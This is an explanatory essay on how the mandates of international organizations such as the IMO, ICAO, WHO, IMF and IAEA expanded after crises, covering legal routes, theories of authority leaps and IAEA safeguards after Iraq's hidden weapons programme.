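# How international organizations' mandates grew after crises

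## What a mandate is and how it can grow

An international organization is a body that states set up by treaty to handle a common task. Its mandate is what that treaty and its members' later decisions authorize it to do. After a few decades, the later decisions can matter more than the treaty and differ greatly from it, as they did at the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping. A conference in Geneva adopted the convention for what is now the IMO in March 1948. Article 2 limited the organization to functions that were "consultative and advisory". It could draft treaties and recommend them to governments, but it could not adopt them. The convention set up a Maritime Safety Committee, but its list of aims mentioned safety only briefly, and the text did not mention pollution. In its own history of the convention, the IMO describes the original emphasis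 as economic, with the aims of ending discrimination in shipping and acting against "unfair restrictive practices" by shipping companies.

The IMO now does a great deal that its founders left out. Preventing marine pollution is one of its purposes, and its environment committee has the same rank as its safety committee. A government can become bound by a new safety or pollution rule because too few governments objected in time. The economic work that the founders stressed barely started. Many governments joined with written reservations, and by the first meeting in January 1959 there were so many of these that the organization had to keep to technical questions.

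Four other organizations have comparable histories. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) was established by a 1944 convention and began work as a permanent body in 1947. The International Peace Institute's profile of the agency, *International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO)*, gives its original task as setting standards for the safe and orderly development of civil aviation. The World Health Organization (WHO) dates from 7 April 1948, and Article 1 of its *Constitution* sets a very broad objective, "the attainment by all peoples of the highest possible level of health". Governments designed the International Monetary Fund (IMF) at Bretton Woods in 1944, and it came into being at the end of 1945. It oversaw a system of fixed but adjustable exchange rates and lent to members that ran short of foreign currency. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was founded in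 1957 to spread the peaceful use of atomic energy and to ensure, as far as it could, that its help served no military purpose.

All five organizations do more now than they did at the start, and many of the additions followed a crisis. A crisis here is a sudden event or discovery that members treat as a serious threat needing an urgent response.

### Four dimensions of growth

Mandate growth is a lasting increase in an organization's subject matter, powers, reach over states, or means.

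A mandate's subject matter is the range of problems the organization may take up. ICAO's has widened from safe and orderly flight to include security, environmental protection and the sustainable development of air transport. Its lawyers were working on hijacking by 1959, and in 1986, after a surge of attacks on aircraft, it set up a fifteen-member expert panel on security. In December 2001, after the September 11 attacks, ICAO added provisions on domestic flights and cockpit protection to its security standards.

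An organization's powers are what it may do about the problems it takes up. They can include studying, advising, drafting rules, adopting them, collecting reports, sending inspectors and imposing penalties. Subject matter and powers can grow at different speeds. The IMO worked on oil pollution from the late 1960s, but the article confining it to advice stayed in force until 1984.

Reach means which states a rule covers and whether any of them may refuse it. The UN Security Council is the extreme case, and few other bodies have comparable reach. The Council's fifteen members adopted Resolution 1540, which obliged every UN member to pass laws against the spread of weapons of mass destruction, though the other members had no vote on it.

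Means are staff and money. They fit the list less neatly than the other items, but they belong there because an organization without inspectors can do little with a right to inspect. A lasting provision of staff or money counts as growth in mandate if it lets the organization do more than it could before. A bigger budget alone doesn't count. IMO members pay mainly according to the tonnage of their merchant fleets, so a country with a growing fleet can pay more each year while the organization gains no new task. A one-off emergency appeal doesn't count either, because the money runs out.

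Mission creep is the slow, barely noticed widening of an organization's tasks, with no single decision that anyone could later identify as the turning point. Growth after a crisis, by contrast, can usually be dated and often involves a vote. The political scientist Christian Kreuder-Sonnen calls the most abrupt and open form of such growth an authority leap. Governments worry about mission creep. Several early members of the IMO made identically worded reservations, warning that they might have to consider withdrawal if the organization moved into purely commercial matters.

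When governments respond to a crisis by founding a new organization, no mandate grows either, though founding and growth can be hard to tell apart. In 1954 a conference in London adopted a convention against oil pollution at sea and agreed to hand it to the IMO, which did not yet have the ratifications it needed to exist. This can reasonably be counted as part of the IMO's founding or as the first growth of its mandate.

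### The legal routes

The most formal way to expand a mandate is to amend the founding treaty. At the WHO, an amendment needs a two-thirds vote of the World Health Assembly, where every member sits, and then acceptance by two thirds of the members under their own constitutional procedures. It then binds all members, including those that voted against it, according to the copy of the text at the National Library of New Zealand. The IMO has much the same rule, plus a twelve-month wait. Its members adopted one set of amendments in 1975, and the United Nations Treaty Series records that it took effect for all of them on 22 May 1982. Another set, which only raised the rank of a committee on port paperwork, took from 1991 to 2008 to come into force.

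Members can instead write a separate treaty, or a protocol (a treaty that supplements an earlier one), without amending the charter. But the new text binds only the states that join it, and the states that matter most may not join. ICAO's first convention on crimes aboard aircraft, the Tokyo Convention, had only a modest effect. The International Peace Institute says this was partly because several states implicated in hijackings refused to sign.

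A resolution of the members' assembly is quicker than changing the charter. It can direct the secretariat (the organization's permanent staff), create committees and start programmes, but it can usually only make recommendations to governments. The IMO set up a legal committee after the Torrey Canyon oil spill of 1967, though its charter did not provide for the committee until fifteen years later.

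Some charters let the assembly make regulations that bind every member state except those that opt out by rejecting them within a fixed period. Under Article 22 of the WHO constitution, reprinted in English in East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1974), a health regulation comes into force for all members after due notice, except members that tell the director-general in time that they reject it or have reservations.

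Tacit acceptance also treats silence as consent, but an amendment takes effect on a set date unless a specified number of parties object first. The International Maritime Organization devised the procedure because amendments to its older treaties needed explicit acceptance by, for example, two thirds of the parties, which caused long delays.

Finally, members can reinterpret the text without changing it. This has some legal basis. In *Legality of the Use by a State of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, treated an organization's founding treaty as a special type of treaty. Its interpreters may consider the objectives the founders assigned, what the organization needs to work effectively, and the organization's own practice. Under the general law of treaties, later practice carries weight where it establishes that the parties agree on what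 the words mean, so a reading that a bare majority adopts over protest has a much weaker claim.

### Implied powers and their limit

The remaining case is an organization that urgently needs a power its charter does not mention. The leading authority is the International Court of Justice's *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949), which also arose from an emergency. In September 1948 gunmen in Jerusalem killed Count Folke Bernadotte, the UN mediator in Palestine. In December the General Assembly, citing a series of "tragic events" that had befallen UN agents, asked the Court whether the UN could itself bring a claim against the government responsible, for both its own losses and the victim's.

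The Charter, the UN's founding treaty, did not settle the matter. The judges inferred from the organs and tasks it set out that the member states must have meant the UN to be a legal person with rights of its own. They added that the UN could not do its work if every claim required joint action by fifty-eight or more foreign ministries. This reasoning covered claims for the UN's own losses. Claims for the victim's losses were harder to justify, because by tradition a person's own state brings them. The Court reasoned that the UN sends people into dangerous places, and that an agent who had to rely on his own government for protection might lose the independence the Charter requires of him. It concluded that the UN held the power to claim on his behalf "by necessary implication as being essential to the performance of its duties".

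That is a generous test. *Jural Personality of the United Nations*, a law-journal comment of the time, observed that the Court had gone beyond the Charter's own articles on legal capacity, since it allowed claims against any responsible government and not only against members. Judge Green Hackworth argued in his dissent that the UN had only delegated and enumerated powers and that others "cannot freely be implied" (International Court of Justice, 1949). He held that an implied power had to flow from an express one, whereas the majority derived it from the organization's functions. The difference is large in practice, because a charter lists few powers and its statements of purpose can be read broadly.

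In 1996 the WHO learned how far its mandate extended. Three years earlier, its assembly had asked the International Court of Justice whether, given the health and environmental effects, a state that used nuclear weapons in war would breach international law. The argument for the WHO's standing had some merit. No health service could cope with even one nuclear explosion, so the only remedy was prevention, which required clarity about the law.

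The International Court of Justice refused to answer the WHO's question about whether using nuclear weapons was lawful, by eleven votes to three according to the United Nations' *Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996*. A specialized agency may put legal questions to the Court only if they arise within the scope of its activities. The judges accepted that the WHO could deal with the health effects of nuclear weapons and prepare for them. But those effects would be the same whether or not the use was lawful, so the question of lawfulness did not relate to any of the WHO's 22 listed functions. Unlike states, which have general competence, organizations have only the powers that states give them for particular common purposes, which the Court called the "principle of speciality". The use of force and disarmament were the responsibility of the UN itself, and the Court answered a similar question from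 the General Assembly on the same day.

The opinion also bears on whether a mandate can grow by vote or by practice. The WHO's assembly had passed its request with the required majority, but the judges held that correct procedure could not validate a decision outside the organization's powers. They also found no established practice to support the request. Earlier WHO resolutions had dealt with the health effects of nuclear weapons but not their legality, and one new, contested resolution could not amount to an agreed reinterpretation.

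Together, the opinions let an organization claim a new power for a task it already has, but not take on a new task merely because that task affects its goals. Among the four dimensions of a mandate, powers can therefore grow by implication, but subject matter much less so. It is unclear how often this limit restrains organizations, because the opinions are advisory, each organ initially judges its own competence, and the WHO ran into the limit only because it asked the Court for an opinion.

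### How weak monitoring and enforcement usually are

Political scientists have tried to measure how much power states actually hand over. Zürn, Tokhi and Binder (2021), in *The International Authority Database*, coded more than 1,000 legal documents from 34 organizations, a sample that they drew from a population of 174 to represent different regions and issue areas. The data run to 2013. For each of seven functions they scored two things between 0 and 1: autonomy, meaning how far decisions escape the control of each individual member, and bindingness, meaning how far the results limit what states may do. They then combined the two with a geometric mean:

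$$\text{authority} = \sqrt{\text{autonomy} \times \text{bindingness}}$$

An organization that scores zero for either autonomy or bindingness scores zero overall. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has plenty of autonomy, but its recommendations bind no state. NATO's decisions are binding, but every member has to agree to them first. An organization with 0.8 for autonomy and 0.2 for bindingness would score 0.4 overall.

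| Function | What it covers | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda setting | Putting policies up for decision | 0.45 |
| Norm interpretation | Settling disputes about what rules mean | 0.37 |
| Rule making | Adopting rules and policies | 0.32 |
| Knowledge generation | Collecting and processing information on problems | 0.27 |
| Enforcement | Imposing costs on states that break rules | 0.17 |
| Monitoring | Checking whether states comply | 0.14 |
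| Evaluation | Reviewing the organization's own work | 0.02 |

States let organizations make proposals and interpret rules far more readily than they let them check compliance. Zürn and colleagues were somewhat surprised that monitoring scored even lower than enforcement. Overall authority rose over the decades, but these two functions grew only weakly. The averages may overstate the organizations' authority, because the database scores each function by the internal body with the most authority. There are exceptions, and at least one organization reached the maximum of 1 for monitoring. Still, a crisis that ends with new rights for inspectors or auditors has led states to expand a kind of authority they normally grant sparingly.

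The database provides limited evidence about the five organizations. It covers only formal rules, so it misses cases where an executive head (the person who leads the secretariat) acts first and finds the authority later. It includes the IMF and the WHO, but not the IAEA, ICAO or the IMO. The IMF's overall score in 2010 was 0.54, double the average of 0.27. Another dataset, UNC's *International authority*, includes the IAEA from 1957, but it mainly covers internal government, such as budgets and the admission of members. The choice of measure also matters a good deal. Among the 33 organizations in both datasets, the WHO ranks tenth on the measure of Zürn and colleagues. On the UNC dataset's two measures, it ranks second for pooling (how far members decide jointly without individual vetoes) and 22nd for delegation to independent bodies.

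## Why a crisis might enlarge a mandate

States seldom let international organizations check on them. When members grant that right after a disaster, the disaster has presumably changed something, but scholars disagree about what. Some focus on what governments want, some on when governments pay attention, and others on the organizations' staff or the politics peculiar to emergencies. A single case can fit several of these explanations, so it helps to know what evidence would count against each.

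### Governments that need more help

The simplest explanation is functional demand. Governments value their independence and give some of it up only when acting alone would be worse. A crisis can show them that it is. For example, a government that learns of an epidemic only when patients arrive at its own hospitals discovers that its safety depends on reporting in other countries.

Ernst Haas, a political scientist who studied the European Coal and Steel Community in the 1950s, described a mechanism he called spillover. Tasks depend on one another, so states that pool one task often find that it works badly until they pool another. A common market in coal, for example, creates pressure to deal with railway freight rates as well. A crisis can expose which task still needs to be pooled, though spillover can also happen without one.

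If the functional demand explanation is right, new powers should match the failure that the crisis exposed, and members should grant them openly by treaty or vote. Cases in which governments lost heavily by acting alone but still did not delegate would count against it. Europe's migration crisis and the first months of COVID-19 may be such cases. In *Emergency Politics After Globalization*, a forum by Heupel, Koenig-Archibugi and colleagues (2021), Christian Kreuder-Sonnen and Jonathan White concede that both damaged international cooperation. A defender can reply that governments must have expected delegation to leave them even worse off. That may be true, but any outcome can be explained this way afterwards. A fair test needs evidence of how governments compared the two options before they decided.

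### A brief opening

Functional demand also does not easily explain timing, because governments can know for years that a rule is inadequate and not change it. Political scientists have tried to explain the delay with punctuated equilibrium, a term borrowed from evolutionary biology. Ministers can attend to only a few problems at once. Voting and ratification rules favour the status quo, and those who benefit from it defend it. Problems therefore build up. When a "focusing event", such as a shipwreck or an attack, draws public attention, opponents find change harder to block until attention moves on.

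If this account is right, mandates should grow mostly soon after shocks, and growth should depend more on how much attention a shock gets than on how much damage it does. Members will often adopt a proposal that somebody had already prepared. Large growth in quiet years would be evidence against the account, as would growth long after the public had lost interest. Members created the IMO's legal committee soon after the Torrey Canyon spill, so the later charter amendment that formalized it isn't evidence against the account.

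Punctuated equilibrium theory explains when a mandate changes better than whether it grows or shrinks. A shock could just as easily give an organization's opponents a chance to cut the mandate back.

### Secretariats with room to move

In both of these accounts, governments make the decisions. Two other accounts start with the organization's staff. Kreuder-Sonnen (2019) reviews these two together in *International authority and the emergency problematique* because both describe mission creep.

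Principal-agent theory, which Darren Hawkins and his co-authors applied to international organizations, treats the members collectively as an employer and the organization as their agent, with interests of its own. The agent's contract is incomplete because no founding treaty can foresee every situation, and its specialists know more about their daily work than the governments do. Hawkins and his co-authors call independent action that the members do not want "slack". Slack is likely where the contract is ambiguous and members lack the means or the unity to punish it. Uncertainty also makes slack more likely, because governments can't tell whether a bad result came from the staff or from events.

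A crisis can increase both uncertainty and disunity, so it should give a secretariat more room to act. But because members generally keep firm control, the theory implies that mandates will grow in small steps that are hard to spot. Not every secretariat wants to take those steps. Andrew Cortell and Susan Peterson argue that how much a secretariat wants independence depends largely on how the organization recruits its staff. The theory would be doubtful if mandates grew as fast under close oversight as under loose oversight, or if most of the growth was what the strongest members had wanted all along.

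Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore explain how mandates grow without assuming that staff are self-interested. They argue that people defer to international bureaucracies because they regard them as expert and morally serious, which lets officials define what counts as a problem. Officials also work by routine, and over time the routines shape what they notice. They come to describe problems in ways that "favor or even require expanded action" by their organizations. Inspectors who have missed something, for example, will sincerely recommend more inspection. Governments may agree because they believe the diagnosis.

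If this explanation is right, proposals for growth should come from the staff first and resemble what the staff already know how to do. A secretariat that argued against taking on a new task would be evidence against it, as would a major expansion that governments drafted themselves.

### Authority leaps

Kreuder-Sonnen thinks these theories fail to explain some of the most important extensions of authority in recent decades, which were informal, abrupt and entirely public. Theories of delegation can explain abrupt change only when states formally agree to it, and theories that start from an organization's staff can explain informal change only when it is slow and obscure.

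He fills the gap with an idea from constitutional law, the state of emergency. Anyone who holds authority is limited by the powers of other institutions, which he calls the horizontal limit, and by the rights of the people or states under that authority, which he calls the vertical limit. In an emergency, leaders argue that respecting these limits would stop them from averting the threat. Critics find it hard to answer this argument without disputing the threat itself, and leaders usually have better information about the threat. The public may accept, or even demand, measures that it would reject in calmer times.

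An authority leap rests on this argument. By definition, it loosens both kinds of limit, and those responsible justify it, at least implicitly, as necessary. Few international organizations have rules for emergencies, so a leap usually happens outside the ordinary legal framework. The organization then has strong reason to call its conduct politically exceptional while denying that it is legally exceptional.

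The main disagreement with principal-agent theory is over who opposes whom. In that theory, the members try to restrain the organization, their agent. In an authority leap, the strongest members often side with the organization, and the conflict is with the states and individuals who bear the burden. Kreuder-Sonnen treats at least the tacit consent of the most powerful members as necessary, since an international organization depends on acceptance and can lose its funding.

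#### The Security Council after September 11

On 28 September 2001, less than three weeks after the attacks on New York and Washington, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1373 without public debate. It required every state to criminalize financial and logistical support for terrorists, freeze their assets and tighten border controls. Until then, most lawyers had understood the Council's role as policing particular conflicts in particular places. Resolution 1373 was in effect legislation, because it named no particular conflict and had no end date.

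Some of Resolution 1373's content came from a 1999 treaty against the financing of terrorism. Only a minority of UN members had signed and ratified that treaty, and the Security Council made those provisions binding on the rest. The United States did most of the drafting, with occasional British help, and Kreuder-Sonnen describes the result as an export of American domestic law. Andrés Franco, deputy ambassador of Colombia, which was then on the Council, later asked, "Who would dare to say anything in that moment?" Several international lawyers concluded that the Council had exceeded its powers, but the permanent members have always maintained that the UN Charter authorized its actions.

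The United States had to change almost nothing at home to meet the new obligations, while some governments in smaller developing countries used them against their domestic opponents. This case is hard to explain with any theory that attributes expansion to an organization's officials, because the body that took the new power consisted of governments.

#### The European Central Bank in the euro crisis

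The European Central Bank (ECB) had a narrow mandate. Its main task was to keep prices stable, and European Union treaties forbade it to lend to governments or buy bonds directly from them. When several eurozone governments came close to default, the bank launched a bond-buying programme in 2010 and announced another in 2012. The programmes made it, in effect, the lender of last resort to governments. Its president in 2010, Jean-Claude Trichet, spoke of an "exceptional intervention", and his successor, Mario Draghi, promised "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro.

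The step was meant to calm the bond markets, and it could do so only if people noticed it. "Mission creep" is therefore a poor description, because it implies an expansion that goes unnoticed.

The European Central Bank also attached conditions to its help, first in requests to individual governments and later as part of the Troika, which it formed with the European Commission and the IMF. This drew it into economic policy, which the EU treaties reserve for national governments. In 2015, in return for a third rescue package, the Troika gained the right to review and potentially block Greek legislation on economic and financial matters.

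Many observers believed that the ECB defied Germany, because the German members of its governing council strongly opposed the bond purchases. Kreuder-Sonnen replies that those members reflected the view of Germany's independent central bank. The German government hesitated at first but came to support the purchases. Mathias Koenig-Archibugi, in the forum by Heupel and colleagues, suggests a possible motive for the government's support. In a survey in early 2012, 61 percent of Germans opposed bailout payments to heavily indebted EU countries and 28 percent favoured them. A central bank that didn't answer to voters could take on part of a burden that elected politicians wanted to avoid.

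If that is right, the leap comes close to functional demand, in that governments wanted a task done, found it burdensome to do themselves, and let an organization do it. The authority leap adds an account of how this could happen without formal consent, and of why debtor states had so little say.

#### Weak points in the theory

An organization that succeeded in taking emergency powers against the determined opposition of its strongest members would contradict the claim about consent. Evidence against the other claims is harder to specify. Many crises have produced no leap. Kreuder-Sonnen chose his cases to show that leaps happen in very different fields, and he accepts that they can't show when one will happen.

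This explanation may also be circular. In the forum by Heupel and colleagues, Jens Steffek observes that in this literature no situation is objectively an emergency, because everything depends on how leaders present it. If an emergency is whatever leaders manage to present as one, people will unsurprisingly accept emergency measures. Kreuder-Sonnen and White answer that emergencies always combine material dangers with human choices. That is reasonable, but testing the explanation would still require a measure of perceived danger that doesn't depend on whether the organization gained power.

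### Ratchet and rollback

After an organization's powers expand suddenly in a crisis, those who gained from the change want to keep the new powers and those who lost want to remove them. The outcome is called a ratchet if the powers become permanent and a rollback if members curb them.

Kreuder-Sonnen gives several reasons to expect that powers gained in a crisis will last. The strongest member states usually benefit from the expansion. Rules that require unanimity or large majorities make a mandate hard to expand, but they also make an expansion hard to reverse. International law can change through practice, so a breach that enough states tolerate can become a precedent. Courts are also reluctant to interfere during a crisis. In 2012 an Irish member of parliament challenged the eurozone's new rescue fund, and the EU's Court of Justice upheld it by appealing to the financial stability of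 the whole currency area. Governments had already agreed a treaty amendment to give the fund a legal basis.

The Security Council also continued to make law, as it did in 2004 with Resolution 1540 on weapons of mass destruction. Brazil, India, Pakistan and others protested that the Council had no authority to legislate for the world, and they won a few changes to the wording. When the Council did much the same in 2014, to stop people travelling abroad to fight for the Islamic State, hardly anyone outside universities objected.

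The Security Council eventually accepted a series of limits on another of its counter-terrorism powers, the blacklisting of terror suspects. Blacklisting imposed severe sanctions on suspects and gave them no legal remedy. A few non-governmental organizations opposed this at first, and a group of states, many lawyers and the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly later joined them. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice struck down the European measures that put the listings into effect, and the Security Council agreed to the limits after further judgments.

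#### Why proportionality might decide

The United States and most of the other permanent members wanted to keep both powers, so their preferences can't explain why only one survived intact. Kreuder-Sonnen's *Emergency powers of international organizations* contains six case studies of what follows such expansions of authority. Summarizing the book in E-International Relations' *International Organizations’ Emergency Powers*, he argues that each side tries to persuade a wider audience, which judges whether the power is proportionate. The audience considers whether the threat was grave enough to need the measure, whether the measure worked, and how much it damaged rights. Eloquence and rank matter less than whether outside conditions make an argument believable.

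In 2004 fear of terrorists with nuclear or chemical weapons was intense, and the Council's legislation interfered only with the sovereignty of states. Its supporters could dismiss objections as "legal niceties". The blacklist, by contrast, deprived individuals of a fair hearing, a right that almost everyone recognizes. The dispute over it also peaked between 2006 and 2012, when the sense of crisis had faded. The same reasoning is meant to explain why members made permanent many of the powers the WHO assumed during SARS, but restricted its authority after the swine flu pandemic.

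The Council's two powers differed in more than one way, which limits what comparing them can show. Opponents of the blacklist could turn to a court with the power to annul European law, while opponents of Resolution 1540 had no comparable recourse. Legal pressure may therefore have contributed as much to the rollback as persuasion did. Kreuder-Sonnen himself, in an article published the same year as his book, attributes the survival of the Council's lawmaking mostly to institutional power and favourable political conditions. The proportionality theory would look weaker if an intrusive and useless power survived long after the fear had passed, or if members removed a mild and clearly effective one.

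Monika Heupel, in the forum by Heupel and colleagues, adds that the Council did more than argue. The committee that oversees Resolution 1540 worked with established bodies in the field, which lent it some of their standing. It asked for written reports like those governments already sent to other UN bodies, and it didn't punish states that ignored it, even when reports due within six months were years late. This approach left potential opponents little to resist, so the ratchet survived partly because the Council didn't use its full power. Heupel also warns against exaggerating the ratchet. By 2021 the Council had passed only three such laws, apart from follow-up resolutions, so states had accepted particular uses of the power without clearly accepting the power in general.

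But even a rarely used power can have effects. In *Securitization and emergency governance in global health*, Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen warn that having emergency powers makes it easier to treat further problems as security threats.

### Crises that weaken the organization in charge

A crisis can also leave an organization with less authority than before. Kreuder-Sonnen and Hofmann, in *The imperfect elasticity of global governance*, argue that the outcome depends on how intense the crisis is and on whether the organization is the obvious one to deal with it. In an intense crisis, the obvious organization faces contradictory demands and takes most of the blame, which prevents it from responding firmly. Less prominent organizations avoid this pressure and can take on work it leaves undone. As the crisis eases, the obvious organization regains authority and the others lose it, though none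 returns fully to its earlier position. The paper applies this argument to the WHO, the EU, the World Food Programme and NATO during COVID-19.

The theory fits poorly with SARS, when the WHO was the obvious organization to respond and its authority grew. It can explain this only if SARS was the less intense crisis, which is plausible, but testing it requires researchers to decide in advance how to measure intensity. If an organization was central to the response and under extreme pressure, yet still expanded its mandate at the height of the crisis, that would be evidence against the theory. The argument also suggests that a gain or loss in a mandate measured in the middle of a crisis may largely disappear within a few years.

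### Would it have happened anyway?

An objection to all these explanations is that the crisis may only have sped up a reform already under way. Diplomats work on drafts for years, and if a disaster strikes shortly before they finish, people credit the disaster with the reform.

Crises sometimes speed up changes that are already under way. A treaty on terrorist financing existed two years before September 11, and WHO members had been negotiating new health regulations for years before SARS, though the talks had stalled. September 11 also widened the reach of the financing rules, because the treaty bound only the states that chose to join it and Resolution 1373 bound every UN member at once. More states might have joined the treaty in time, but it is much less likely that all of them would have.

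The way to settle such cases is to compare the last draft before the crisis with the text members adopted. If the two are nearly identical and agreement was already close, the crisis probably changed little except the timing. If the adopted text contains powers that members had previously refused, the crisis did more than change the timing. It also helps to know whether similar reforms elsewhere advanced in the same years without a disaster. The existence of a draft proves little, because reformers who expect an opportunity will prepare a draft in advance, and some of those drafts would never have been adopted without a crisis.

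## Growth that each state must accept: IAEA safeguards after Iraq

The IAEA uses safeguards, which include accounting, seals, cameras and inspections, to check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its role in nuclear safety stayed largely advisory even after the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima, but its safeguards inspectors enter plants and can contradict a government's account of what happens there.

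Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can enter a country only under an agreement between the agency and that state. The agency's 35-state Board of Governors can therefore approve a new inspection power, but it has no force in a country until the government accepts it. After inspectors discovered a secret weapons programme in Iraq in 1991, the Board approved the most intrusive inspection rules the agency had ever had. Since 1997, the agency has been asking governments to accept them.

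### From listed items to all nuclear material

The oldest type of agreement still in use follows information circular INFCIRC/66, which the Board adopted in 1965 and later extended. These item-specific agreements cover only the reactors, fuel and equipment that the parties list. Typically, a supplier country sold a reactor and wanted assurance that the buyer would not use it to make a bomb. If the buyer built another reactor on its own, inspectors had no right to see it. India, Israel and Pakistan still have agreements of this type, according to an IAEA summary republished by Energy Jobline (2025). All three have nuclear weapons, though Israel has never confirmed it.

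The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, widened the coverage of safeguards. It recognizes five nuclear-weapon states and requires every other party to accept safeguards on all its nuclear material. IAEA members negotiated a standard text, which the agency published in 1972 as INFCIRC/153, and agreements that follow it are called comprehensive safeguards agreements. Mayhew's *Proactive or Reactive*, a review of attempts to reform safeguards, describes this as a change of purpose. The earlier agreements guarded against misuse of what a state had imported, and the comprehensive ones also guard against misuse of what it has built itself.

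No inspection failure comparable to Iraq preceded the expansion of safeguards under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Cuban missile crisis and China's first nuclear test in 1964 were arguably the crises behind the treaty, but neither exposed a fault in the agency's inspections. Governments feared that many more states would soon have the bomb, and states that renounced it were promised disarmament and access to civilian technology. The agency can evidently gain a great deal of authority without a scandal, though in this case it took a separate treaty that offered states something in return.

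Comprehensive safeguards worked much like a financial audit, as Pierre Goldschmidt, then the agency's head of safeguards, wrote in the IAEA Bulletin (1999). Plant operators kept accounts of their nuclear material, and the state reported the totals. Inspectors counted and weighed items, measured their radiation and checked the seals and camera recordings. They wanted to detect in time the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly the amount needed for a first bomb. On routine visits they could go only to agreed "strategic points" in each plant, so they could check whether a state's declaration was correct but had little means of telling whether it was complete.

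### What inspectors found in Iraq

Iraq had joined the NPT and accepted a comprehensive safeguards agreement. After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 687 on 3 April 1991, which asked the IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, to take charge of verifying the dismantlement of Iraq's nuclear weapons programme. Blix had sent staff to New York while American officials were preparing the resolution. The inspector Demetrius Perricos, one of the staff, recalls in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, an oral history from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, that they wanted to protect the agency's rights. They secured the nuclear part of the work for the agency. The new UN commission that was to provide logistics had only three or four people, but it found the agency an aircraft, and the first team reached Iraq in mid-May.

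Over the following months, inspectors uncovered a large effort to build a nuclear bomb. Iraq had tried several ways of enriching uranium, which means raising the share of the isotope that sustains a nuclear explosion. One was electromagnetic separation, which the United States had used during the Second World War and most specialists considered obsolete. Some of the secret work took place at sites the IAEA had been visiting, in buildings next to the ones it inspected, according to *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (2010), a history from Brookhaven National Laboratory.

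The Brookhaven history finds some fault with how the agency carried out its inspections but mostly blames the system. INFCIRC/153 in effect confined inspectors to points inside declared plants and gave the agency little information about anything else in the country. A hidden plant that used no declared material left no gap in the accounts. Iraq broke its agreement by not declaring the plant, but the agency had no practical way of finding out.

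The inspectors of 1991 did much better because the Security Council had imposed far wider access on Iraq after its defeat. No government would have agreed to such access voluntarily. The inspections showed what broad access could reveal, but it was still unclear how much of it other states would accept.

### The quick decisions of 1992

The agency's General Conference, where all members sit, asked for stronger safeguards in September 1991. The secretariat had submitted its first proposals by October, and the Board approved a revised version in February 1992.

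The Board reaffirmed the agency's right to carry out special inspections, which INFCIRC/153 already provided for. These are visits beyond the routine ones, which the agency can request if it believes that a state has not given it all the information it needs. The Board also called for states to submit design information as soon as they decided to build a plant. Previously they could wait until the plant was nearly ready to receive nuclear material. A year later the Board endorsed a voluntary scheme for reporting trade in nuclear material and equipment, in which 52 states had taken part by late 1999.

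The Board's speed fits the idea that a shock briefly makes change easier. But the Board moved quickly where it could present the change as applying existing agreements, and the more intrusive measures took another five years.

### North Korea refuses a special inspection

North Korea soon tested the reaffirmed right. Its comprehensive agreement took effect in 1992, and inspectors began checking its first declaration, which reported a single, small separation of plutonium. They wiped surfaces in the plant and had laboratories analyse the particles, a technique the IAEA had begun to use more regularly in Iraq. Mayhew calls the results incontrovertible evidence of undeclared reprocessing, the chemical extraction of plutonium from used reactor fuel.

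Blix wanted access to two sites that the agency suspected of holding waste from this work. In February 1993 he showed the Board American satellite photographs of them and requested a special inspection, which the Board supported. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the NPT. In April the Board reported North Korea to the Security Council. The Council did not force the country to accept the inspection, and the United States bargained with it directly. At the end of 1999 the IAEA Bulletin still reported difficulties in verifying that first declaration. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002 and tested a nuclear device in 2006.

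The new laboratory methods had worked, but invoking the legal right had not. Blix's part does not fit easily with theories that attribute growth to staff ambition, because he used the mandate boldly but hardly made an authority leap. He took the initiative and presented one member's intelligence to the Board, which alarmed some governments, but he relied on a right already in the text and obtained the Board's backing first.

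The refusal also showed a weakness of special inspections that better drafting couldn't remove. Because they are exceptional, asking for one amounts to an accusation. Inspectors can use wider access without accusing anyone if they use it routinely everywhere.

### Programme 93+2 and the protocol

In September 1992 Blix asked the agency's standing advisory group on safeguards for ideas on detecting undeclared activities while keeping costs down. The group reported in April 1993, but Board members wanted the legal, financial and political consequences worked out. In December 1993 the Board therefore launched a two-year development programme, which became known as Programme 93+2. The NPT's members were due to decide in 1995 whether to extend the treaty, which added to the pressure for results.

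The secretariat presented its proposals in June 1995 in two parts. It believed that it could carry out Part 1 under existing agreements and recommended that it seek new legal authority for Part 2. The list in the IAEA Bulletin shows where the line eventually fell:

| Matter | Under existing comprehensive agreements | With an additional protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Information on nuclear work | Plant designs from the decision to build onwards | Mines, waste, fuel-cycle research and every building on a nuclear site |
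| Trade and manufacture | Voluntary reports on trade | Required reports on making and exporting sensitive technology |
| Inspector access | More unannounced visits within routine inspections | Short-notice access to any building on a nuclear site, and access to other relevant places |
| Environmental samples | Only where inspectors already had access | Other locations, when the agency considers it necessary |
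| Remote monitoring | Data sent from cameras and sensors at declared plants | A right to use satellite and other communications systems |

The Board took note of the plan for Part 1, and the secretariat went ahead. By late 1999 it had collected reference samples at 12 enrichment plants in seven countries and at 77 complexes of hot cells, which are shielded rooms for handling highly radioactive material.

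For Part 2, the secretariat drafted the Model Additional Protocol (INFCIRC/540), an agreement that each state could add to its existing one. Committee 24, a special committee of the Board, negotiated the text in four sessions between July 1996 and April 1997, and the Board approved it on 15 May 1997. *Creation of the Model Additional Protocol* (2010), a Brookhaven paper, attributes the short negotiation to the secretariat's fairly complete draft.

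Under the protocol, a state first makes an expanded declaration of its nuclear potential as well as its nuclear material. The agency compares this with what it knows from inspections, samples and open sources, and can question any inconsistency. It can then request complementary access, normally with 24 hours' notice. The notice can be as short as two hours for a building on a site where inspectors are already working. Inspectors in Iraq in the 1980s could do little to check such a building. The state may shield commercial secrets as long as the agency can still settle its question.

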